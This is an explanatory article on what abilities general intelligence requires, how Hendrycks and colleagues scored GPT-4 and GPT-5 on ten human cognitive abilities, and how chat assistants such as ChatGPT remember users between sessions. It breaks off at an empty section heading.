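# Prerequisites of general intelligence and which AI systems have them

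## What a prerequisite of general intelligence is

General intelligence is the ability to do or learn the wide range of mental tasks that people can. A machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Mark Gubrud used in a 1997 paper and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with independently in 2001. People usually contrast AGI with narrow systems, which engineers build or train for one kind of task, such as chess. A prerequisite of general intelligence is an ability that a system needs in order to count as generally intelligent or to become so. Researchers have proposed long lists of prerequisites, but much of the argument about present systems concerns three: lasting memory, applying old learning to new domains, and understanding cause and effect.

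An ordinary job requires all three. Suppose a technician looks after one bottling machine for eight months. In March it jams, and after a day's search she finds that a guide rail has worked loose. In September it jams again with the same rattle, and she checks the rail first. To do this, she has to remember a single event from six months earlier in enough detail to use it. In May the factory installs a filling unit that is new to her. She has worked on dairy pumps, so she expects the new valves to stick if cleaning fluid dries in them, and they do. Psychologists call this effect of earlier learning on a new task "transfer".

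All summer, the machine jams mostly on days when the motor runs hot, so the manager wants to buy a fan. The technician isn't sure it would help. The operators run the line faster when orders are large, and the speed could be causing both the heat and the jams. If so, a fan would cool the motor without stopping the jams. To find out, she runs the line fast with the motor cooled, then slowly with the motor warm, and counts the jams each time. She could not have determined the cause from a log of temperatures and jams alone, however long.

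### Three definitions of the goal

The prerequisites of general intelligence depend on how AGI is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The paper scores two OpenAI models on ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. The storage of new memories, hearing and speed each count for a tenth of the total score. Touch and motor skill are left out because the test is meant to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

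Other definitions count a system as AGI once it can do most of what people are paid to do. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describes this as a redefinition that replaces cognition with economics. It also changes the prerequisites. The technician needs hands, so dexterity becomes a requirement, and a replacement for her has to be cheap enough to employ. Inner abilities count only where the work fails without them. Hendrycks and colleagues object that money is a poor guide to generality, since the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. This objection is strongest against the crudest version of the definition, the $100 billion profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered as the mark of AGI. It is weaker against "most jobs", because a single system that could do most jobs would have to be fairly general. But a thousand narrow systems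 might cover the same jobs between them, which would change the economy without any one machine meeting the cognitive definition.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines intelligence by the ability to learn instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* follows that approach and defines AGI as the ability to pick up any skill that a person can, "as efficiently as a human can". This definition depends on how little experience a system needs to become good at something new, so a large stock of knowledge doesn't count by itself. ARC Prize singles out exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as the abilities for its latest test. It doesn't include lasting memory, although it's hard to see how a system could be said to have acquired a skill if it lost it overnight.

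In the bottling machine example, someone who held the educated-adult view would give the AI system a set of memory and reasoning tests. The factory owner would want to know whether she still needed to employ a technician. Chollet would measure how many weeks of training the system needed to learn the technician's job.

These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological profile or skill acquisition did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone.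 The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date, but the definitions still conflict.

The disagreement became public in February 2026, when *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued that it does. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, the paper ranks evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals to revolutionary discoveries, and credits the leading language models with the first two. Marcus replied that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. He also co-wrote, with 32 others, the educated-adult definition, under which a system can excel at mathematics and still not qualify because it lacks memory.

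### Three senses of "necessary"

People who call an ability a prerequisite may mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of support.

Some abilities are necessary by definition. If AGI means a system that learns new skills as efficiently as people do, then a system that can learn nothing new is not AGI, however much it already knows, and no experiment could show otherwise. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that a system behind people in any one of their ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That is true, but it follows from including the faculty on the list. They acknowledge that this leaves open which real tasks, if any, a weakness in, say, attention would impair. Experiments are needed to answer that question.

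An ability can also be necessary in one design and unnecessary in another. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a machine with a part called the critic, which predicts how badly a situation will turn out. The critic learns by looking up past situations in a memory and comparing them with what followed. Without the memory it has nothing to learn from, so memory is a prerequisite in this machine. A machine without a critic might not need that memory.

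LeCun's claim that scaling is not enough has the same form. It concerns models that learn by predicting text in discrete pieces. LeCun argued that such training suits words but works poorly for continuous signals like video, which has too many possible next moments to list. If so, this kind of model needs something more, but it does not follow that every general machine needs the parts in LeCun's sketch. Some evidence also suggests that the descendants of those models have acquired part of what LeCun thought missing. ARC Prize reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and used them to plan its moves. The games are deterministic and closed-ended, however, so the result does not show whether such models can handle the harder case of video and the physical world.

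People also happen to have some abilities that general intelligence does not require. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) confined its claims to machines meant to learn as people do, and called it perfectly reasonable to build machines that learn in other ways. It cites a textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds. Speed may be one of these inessential abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues include reaction time and the quick handling of a mouse pointer in their score, while Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Researchers at Google DeepMind think it likely that some features of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues go further and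 count many of these features as inessential.

People are still the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a list of human abilities is a sensible place to look for prerequisites. But an ability isn't necessarily a prerequisite just because people have it.

### What the rival lists share

Lake and colleagues wanted to explain why people learn so much from so little. Their favourite example was Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The best-known game-playing network of the time had trained on each such game for about 924 hours. A person could become competent by watching an expert for a few minutes and playing a few rounds. Someone who knew the game could also switch to a new aim, such as surviving with as few points as possible, with little or no further practice. Lake and colleagues conjectured that this requires a model of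 how the game works, separate from any particular goal, so that the player can make a new plan when the goal changes.

Their list of ingredients follows from cases like this one. Intuitive physics (objects persist and do not pass through each other) and intuitive psychology (other agents have goals) appear in infancy. They add causal models, compositionality (building new ideas out of familiar parts), and learning-to-learn, in which earlier tasks speed up later ones. The last ingredient is a way to run all of this fast enough to act in real time. They take no position on whether any of these ingredients is innate.

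LeCun lists six components of an intelligent system. Perception estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from an action. A cost module rates how uncomfortable each outcome would be, an actor searches for the actions with the lowest expected cost, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. A configurator sets up the other components for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, and can predict a skid without first experiencing one.

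Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties to provide a basis for testing. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks.

| Ability | Lake and colleagues | LeCun | Burnell and colleagues |
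|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting effects from causes | Causal models, intuitive physics | World model | Causal knowledge (under memory), causal problem solving |
| Planning | Planning with a learned model | Actor together with world model | Part of executive functions |
| Using old learning on new tasks | Learning-to-learn, compositionality | One world model, reconfigured for each task | Concept formation, analogical reasoning |
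| Keeping information | No separate item | Short-term memory | Memory |
| Understanding other minds | Intuitive psychology | No separate module | Social cognition |
| Motives | Discussed, not a main ingredient | Cost module | Goal-setting only |

Causal prediction, planning and transfer appear in all three lists, though their prominence varies widely. Lake and colleagues treat causality as what connects the other ingredients, while the Google DeepMind taxonomy includes it only as a sub-entry in two places. The agreement is some evidence that these abilities are prerequisites, but it is weaker than agreement between independent lists would be, because all three draw on the same research into human cognition and LeCun cites Lake.

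Memory is an unusual case because only the 2026 list treats it as a full faculty, with separate entries for facts, events, skills, things to do later, and useful forgetting. Lake and colleagues don't list it separately, and LeCun's memory module is a short-term one, though he likens it to the hippocampus. This is probably because they were thinking of slow learners. A network that trained for 924 hours on a game kept the skill once training ended, and the criticism was that learning took so long. Systems that learn something in seconds and lose it by the next day are a more recent problem, which comes from the way language models work.

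### How a language model learns, and what it loses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for each token that could come next. Its weights, the numbers inside the network, determine those scores. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training shapes the model into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, so answering questions doesn't change them.

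Anything particular to the job therefore has to reach the model through its context window, the text and other input that it can take into account at one time. If the window contains the manual for the new filling unit and a few solved faults, the model will probably diagnose the next fault better. This improvement, which involves no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. It can be very quick, but it lasts only as long as the material stays in the window, and a new session starts without it. A model that traced the jam to the loose rail in March would have to start the search again in September, unless the March notes were put back in its window. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and they argue that robust behaviour needs learning that is continual and lasting.

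The "something" is usually the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and earlier messages. When a history grows too long for the window, the harness can replace it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. The model no longer sees what the shorter version leaves out. If a summary of the March repair mentions the rail but omits the rattle, the clue that mattered in September is no longer in the window.

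A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its unfamiliar games in two harnesses. The plain one let the model carry forward notes it had written for itself. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. At the maximum setting for reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the plain harness and 98.6% in the other. The gap was wider at the low setting, where it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

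### When one ability stands in for another

Results like these make it unclear which ability produced a good score. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to describe cases where a strength compensates for a weakness. Their main example is the use of huge context windows in place of long-term memory, as when a programmer pastes in an entire codebase because the model cannot remember it from the day before. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, strains the model's attention and fails on tasks with weeks of accumulated context. Search is another example, because looking facts up can hide how unreliably a model recalls them. A searchable database is also not a record of the model's own experience.

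Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness. They also note that tools can invalidate a test. For example, a quiz on historical events no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet.

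The Google DeepMind view seems right for the factory owner. If the bottles keep moving, it makes no difference whether the fault history is stored in weights or in a text file. It is therefore better to define the prerequisite as a task, keeping what was learned in March usable in September, than as a component. But anything that substitutes for the component has to do the whole task. A technician with amnesia and an excellent logbook can't look up a fault that seemed too trivial to record, and a written description of a rattle is a poor replacement for having heard it. How far notes and compaction can close that gap is an empirical question, and the 2025 judgement that long contexts fail over weeks was about the systems of that year.

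A large amount of training can also stand in for understanding. Lake and colleagues discuss PhysNet, a network that Facebook researchers trained to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on synthetic images, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer that one question about towers of two to four cubes. People can also predict, without new training, what would happen if someone glued two blocks together, swapped wood for lead or bumped the table. Only changed questions like these can show whether a system understands physics or has just had a lot of practice at the original question.

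## GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored on ten human cognitive abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on the same ten human cognitive abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, got 57%. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult in every ability. GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. How close it was to general intelligence depends largely on how much weight the zero for memory storage deserves.

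### Where the ten abilities come from

The list is adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis. Suppose a thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, general facts, number series and pattern puzzles. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, but some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. Vocabulary might correlate at 0.72 with general facts but at only 0.36 with number series.

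A factor analyst looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the table of correlations. Each test depends on a factor to a degree called its loading. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.9 on one factor and general facts a loading of 0.8, the predicted correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Number series and pattern puzzles might share a second factor. The analyst then has to interpret the factors, and would probably call these two "knowledge" and "reasoning". Factors can correlate with each other. If these two have a correlation of 0.5 and number series has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning, its predicted correlation with vocabulary is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, as in the table. The analyst can then look for a higher factor that accounts for the correlation between factors.

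A century of such work produced a three-level hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, are at the bottom, broad abilities are above them, and a general factor that psychologists call *g* is at the top. Psychologists described two of the broad abilities before the full theory existed. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that fluid ability generally peaks and declines earlier in life than crystallised knowledge does. This difference is a reason to think they are distinct abilities and not just a convenient way to sort tests.

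Most major IQ tests now follow the theory, openly or implicitly. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing. They have usually given models a collection of benchmarks and treated the results as evidence for or against generality. Hendrycks and colleagues instead start from the human abilities and look for tests of each.

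### What the models had to do

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among its smaller parts. The test battery is a set of task descriptions, so anyone can grade a model by hand. Some of the pass marks come from existing benchmarks and exams. For example, top scores on two Advanced Placement physics exams are enough to pass physics, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers and can still answer correctly when the questions change slightly.

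| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | Find the critical points of a function | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 | Induction (2), adaptation (1) |
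| Working memory | Decide whether two tone sequences match | 2 | 4 | Sound (2), vision (3), combining senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | Reproduce a limerick after a delay | 0 | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 | Fluency (2), hallucination (4) |
| Visual processing | Find the net that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), generation (1), reasoning (2), scanning (1) |
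| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, voice, rhythm, music (1 each) |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image quickly | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten speed tests (7) |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, mostly because of gains in reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6) and hearing (6). It did not improve on GPT-4 in either kind of long-term memory.

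GPT-5 failed completely only on memory storage, but that accounts for less than a quarter of its 43 missing points. It lost 16 points on vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that depend on them. It lost another 7 on speed, partly because several of the speed tests use images or sound, which it handled slowly.

The scoring is also coarse. Induction, for example, is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the figure that completes a pattern. A model takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions. It scores nothing if it does worse than the median person, one point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two points above that. A model at the 49th percentile on both versions therefore gets the same zero as one that answers at random.

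### Ten points for remembering

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for memory storage into four for associations, three for the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall, so a zero means no points for any of these. In one task, an evaluator introduces the AI to several invented people and, after "48 hours' worth of experiences", asks which one is the botanist. In another, a user mentions a change in weight and a week later asks for a body mass index, to see whether the AI uses the new figure. The AI might also learn a cipher and have to apply it two days later, given only its name. In a word-list task, it has to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be on the list.

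The models must recall the information in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts. Hendrycks and colleagues give no results for individual tasks, but the zeros are expected given how the models work. A conversation doesn't change the weights, and a new session begins with an empty context window, so nothing from the earlier session remains. Memorising a list within one session counts towards working memory instead.

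Some chat products save notes about a user and put them into the context window of later sessions. The rules give internet search as an example of a tool to disable but don't specify whether the evaluator should also disable saved notes. That choice could greatly affect the score, because saved notes might be enough to complete the body mass index task even if the underlying model had learned nothing.

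The new-session rule prevents a large context window from being counted as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give credit for long contexts elsewhere, and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text and for reading long documents. They consider using long contexts in place of storage a capability contortion. They suggest that real storage could be a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that the system would keep adjusting from experience.

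The length of time a context window can substitute for memory keeps changing. Todd put the limit at about a week in *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was current. That would cover the 48-hour tests if they allowed a continuous session, but it wouldn't cover the technician's months from March to September.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, as a failure of memory retrieval. An evaluator might turn off search and ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign. There was no such campaign, so the model should reject the question. To earn any of the four points for accuracy, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions from OpenAI. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025).

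"Retrieval" is only part of the problem. If a fact was never in the weights, no retrieval process could find it, and the model's mistake is failing to detect that it lacks the fact. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that a good SimpleQA score also requires a model to detect its uncertainty and sometimes decline to answer. That ability would fit better under metacognition, a separate faculty in the taxonomy of Burnell and colleagues.

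### Causes and bodies

Causal inference is not one of the ten abilities, and the tasks closest to it are spread across different ones. One common-sense question is what will probably happen to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. GPT-5 got full marks for common sense, but a model can answer such a question from the many descriptions of broken bottles in its training text. IntPhys 2, a harder test of physical understanding from Meta, requires the AI to judge whether scenes in videos are physically possible. The pass mark is 85%, and Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance.

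Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is also related. The closest thing to an experiment is the one-point test of adaptation, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards without being told the rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 didn't pass, which requires fewer than 15 errors. Even this test has no confounder, and the player only has to discover a rule that someone else chose. A system could score 100% on the battery without being able to tell whether heat causes jams or line speed causes both, and so could still recommend buying the fan.

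The battery also leaves out physical skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that an AGI has a body. Their test of pointer control uses a virtual mouse, and a question about closing a suitcase only requires identifying which line in a picture the zipper should follow. They list the omission of kinaesthetic ability as one of the limits of their definition. A machine could therefore get the full score without being able to tighten a guide rail.

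### What one zero should cost

GPT-5's total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, its geometric mean is zero, whatever its other scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is an argument against simple averaging. They average the scores anyway, but warn that the total could mislead. They give the example of an AI that scores 90% but has no memory storage, and so would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

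Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the two means. If $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the ability scores, a whole family of averages has the form

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \cdots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. The coherence score is the average height of the curve between the two ends:

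$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp.$$

| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published scores give. Fourati gets 16% at $p = 0$, where the true geometric mean is zero, by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula doesn't break down. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. With the published scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if the replacement is one millionth of full marks and about 39% if it is one hundredth.

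The coherence score therefore depends largely on one category. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that its score for memory storage rises from 0% to 30%. On the published scores, that change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% but the coherence score from about 24% to about 54%. Such a large increase is reasonable if memory really is a bottleneck for everything else, but if an evaluator could add the same three points to the mean by allowing saved notes, the coherence score would depend heavily on a testing rule.

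Fourati argues that even 24% is too high, because the ability scores are themselves averages. Taking geometric means within each ability reduces GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to nearly zero. But part of that drop comes from GPT-5's failures on rhythm and music, which are worth one point each and seem too minor to cancel out its full marks for speech recognition.

The same problem arises with people. A deaf adult could score zero for auditory processing, and a strict geometric mean would put that person's general intelligence at zero. An average that becomes zero when any score is zero makes sense only if every ability is essential, and including an ability in a human test battery doesn't establish that it is. The argument that memory is essential has to be based on what a system without it fails to do.

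Fourati also offers outside evidence that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This support is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities, and there's no particular reason they should agree.

### Human differences and machine design

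A more basic objection is that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, and it needn't describe how a machine works. Factor analysis shows which scores vary together across a population, but it doesn't identify the process that produced them. It would miss an ability that everyone had to the same degree, even if nobody could think without it, because scores for that ability wouldn't vary. That might be one reason causal inference has no heading of its own, since nearly every adult can work out simple causes.

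A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Raven's matrices test reasoning in people because most people can easily see the shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text, and that they did better than most people on the text version. For those models, the picture version probably measured visual perception as much as reasoning.

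Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that evidence for each of two inferences doesn't automatically support combining them, because the system, the population or the conditions may differ between the two. For example, psychologists have good evidence that their tests measure certain abilities in people, and an evaluator may have good evidence that GPT-5 passed a version of one of those tests. Concluding that GPT-5 has the ability the test measures in people requires further evidence.

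Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept the objection. They note that reasoning tests strongly predict how well people do on other cognitive tests, but may not do so for AI systems. They therefore treat a Raven's score as a direct measure of inductive reasoning, not as a proxy for overall intelligence. They also give all ten abilities the same weight because they don't know which matter most in a machine.

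This deals with the weights better than with the list of abilities. Equal weights are neutral only after someone has decided how to divide them up into separate abilities. Long-term memory gets 20% of the total because storage and retrieval are separate headings. If they shared one heading, GPT-5 would score 61%. If there were instead an eleventh heading for bodily movement and GPT-5 scored zero on it, the total would fall to 52%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights and tasks would be reasonable. The individual results are more robust than the total. For example, GPT-5 couldn't identify the botanist in a new session, and that remains true under any theory of machine intelligence.

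### Which gaps need a breakthrough

Khoja (one of the definition's 33 authors) and Hiscott used the profile to estimate how much work remained. They sort advances into three sizes, from smallest to largest: ordinary research and engineering; a "standard breakthrough", such as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024; and a paradigm shift, comparable to the arrival of pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They judge that every gap except memory storage needs only ordinary research and engineering.

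Their best evidence is the trend in vision scores. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. On hallucination, they note that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often than OpenAI's, so a large improvement was evidently possible with known methods. A startup called Sesame AI had produced much better voice models than the large AI companies, so they think hearing lagged mainly because those companies gave it low priority.

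The argument is weakest on intuitive physics. The best models scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, so Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to extend. They argue instead that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That may be right, but LeCun claims that this ability needs a different kind of training, and a few months of ordinary progress on other tests doesn't settle the disagreement.

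Khoja and Hiscott expect memory storage to require a standard breakthrough, perhaps one that lets models update their weights in use, but not a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with perfect scores elsewhere and no memory storage would get 90%, so no model can exceed 95% without earning more than half of the memory points. The forecast therefore depends on progress in memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott consider the hardest gap to predict. It also depends on what counts as memory storage, since ordinary engineering might be enough if saved notes are allowed and work well enough.

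No one appears to have published scores for a 2026 model on all ten abilities. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with an agent harness to score above 57%, with gains especially in memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. In September, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence. Astra had strong results in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the other proposed dimensions.

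The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so parts of the profile are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on the adaptation test, which Hendrycks and colleagues link to the ARC-AGI-3 games, and GPT-6 Astra has since nearly mastered those games. Its results there are not evidence about memory between sessions, for which GPT-5's zero in 2025 is still the latest published score on this scale.

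## How chat assistants remember people and events between sessions

Someone who tells ChatGPT about a peanut allergy in March can get a nut-free recipe from it in April, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The software around the model saves notes on earlier conversations and gives some of them to the model in new ones, so GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage may not describe what ChatGPT users notice.

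### From a remark in March to an answer in April

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT in March to plan a week of school lunches and mentions that her son Leo is allergic to peanuts. In April she opens a new chat and asks for a birthday cake recipe. To give a safe answer, the system must have saved the allergy and kept it when condensing its notes. It must then find the note when the question is about cake, and put it where the model can read it.

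ChatGPT's original memory, launched in April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues from the user, such as an instruction to remember something. It might not have saved a passing remark about lunches. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from past chats without being asked. The first version only supplemented the saved notes, but OpenAI evaluated the June 2026 version without them.

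Dreaming also condenses material from many conversations into one description of the user and revises it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, though the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reported that they can't see everything the system stores.

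Years of chats wouldn't fit in a context window, so some condensing is hard to avoid. Condensing means choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the questions will be. Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, argue that this is the wrong time to choose, because a later search of the notes can't recover what was left out. If the lunch conversation was condensed to "plans school lunches for Leo", the April search would find nothing about peanuts unless it also covered the original chat.

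OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how ChatGPT searches its memories, but open-source systems show the usual methods. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from a conversation. It converts each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the facts whose embeddings are closest to that of the new question. Zep builds a graph, in which Leo and peanuts would be two points joined by the link "is allergic to", and records the dates when each link held. BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It could find the allergy if the user wrote "a cake for Leo", but probably not if she wrote "a cake for my son". Embeddings should handle the change of wording better, but notes about earlier cakes might still rank above a note about peanuts.

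The harness then adds the retrieved text to the context window, where the model reads it with the user's message. Some systems include their most important notes every time, so they don't have to search for them. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps two text files, one for general knowledge and one for past events. After each reset, its context window includes the whole general knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each past event. An allergy recorded in the general knowledge file would therefore be in the window after every reset. However, the number of notes worth including every time grows with each year of use.

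The model may also fail to use a note that is in its context window. In a test of tool-using agents, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the system retrieved the correct value in 55 of the hardest cases, but the agent used it in only 30 of them. Other models overuse their notes. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned an irrelevant note about an apple, while Anthropic's Claude ignored it.

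Claude's memory seems to resemble ChatGPT's in at least one respect. Reece (2026), a software developer, wrote after the June update that "Claude has dreams too". Reece found the memory of coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex more transparent, because they store it in ordinary text files.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and keeps its memories current as time passes. According to The Decoder, the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping memories current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. OpenAI designed the tests around the kinds of requests it wanted ChatGPT to handle better, so the scores are better evidence of progress than of how often memory fails in ordinary use.

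### Four kinds of memory from psychology

Engineers describe these systems with terms from psychology, mostly as defined in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The paper takes four types of memory from Soar, a 1980s problem-solving program whose designers had drawn on theories of human memory. Working memory holds what the agent is dealing with now, including its goals and intermediate reasoning. Episodic memory stores sequences of past events, semantic memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores the rules that determine what the agent does.

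In ChatGPT, the context window serves as working memory. The transcript of the March chat is episodic memory, and the fact that Leo can't eat peanuts is semantic memory. Procedural memory is mostly in the weights and the harness's code. Dreaming turns episodes into facts, which resembles what psychologists call consolidation in people.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that episodic and semantic memory have separate names in the 2023 scheme but follow the same rules. It proposes that a fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. The first rule seems right, but the second would have failed the bottling technician, who needed to remember a single jam six months later.

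Some evidence also suggests that consolidation can lose the useful part of an experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared an agent that had only its raw episodes with one that had only the general lessons a model had drawn from them. The raw episodes provided nearly all of the benefit of memory, and the lessons alone did no better than no memory. This result may apply less to chat assistants, because the agents were solving problems, and a lesson about a problem is easier to get wrong than a fact about a child's diet.

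### A designed memory or a plain log

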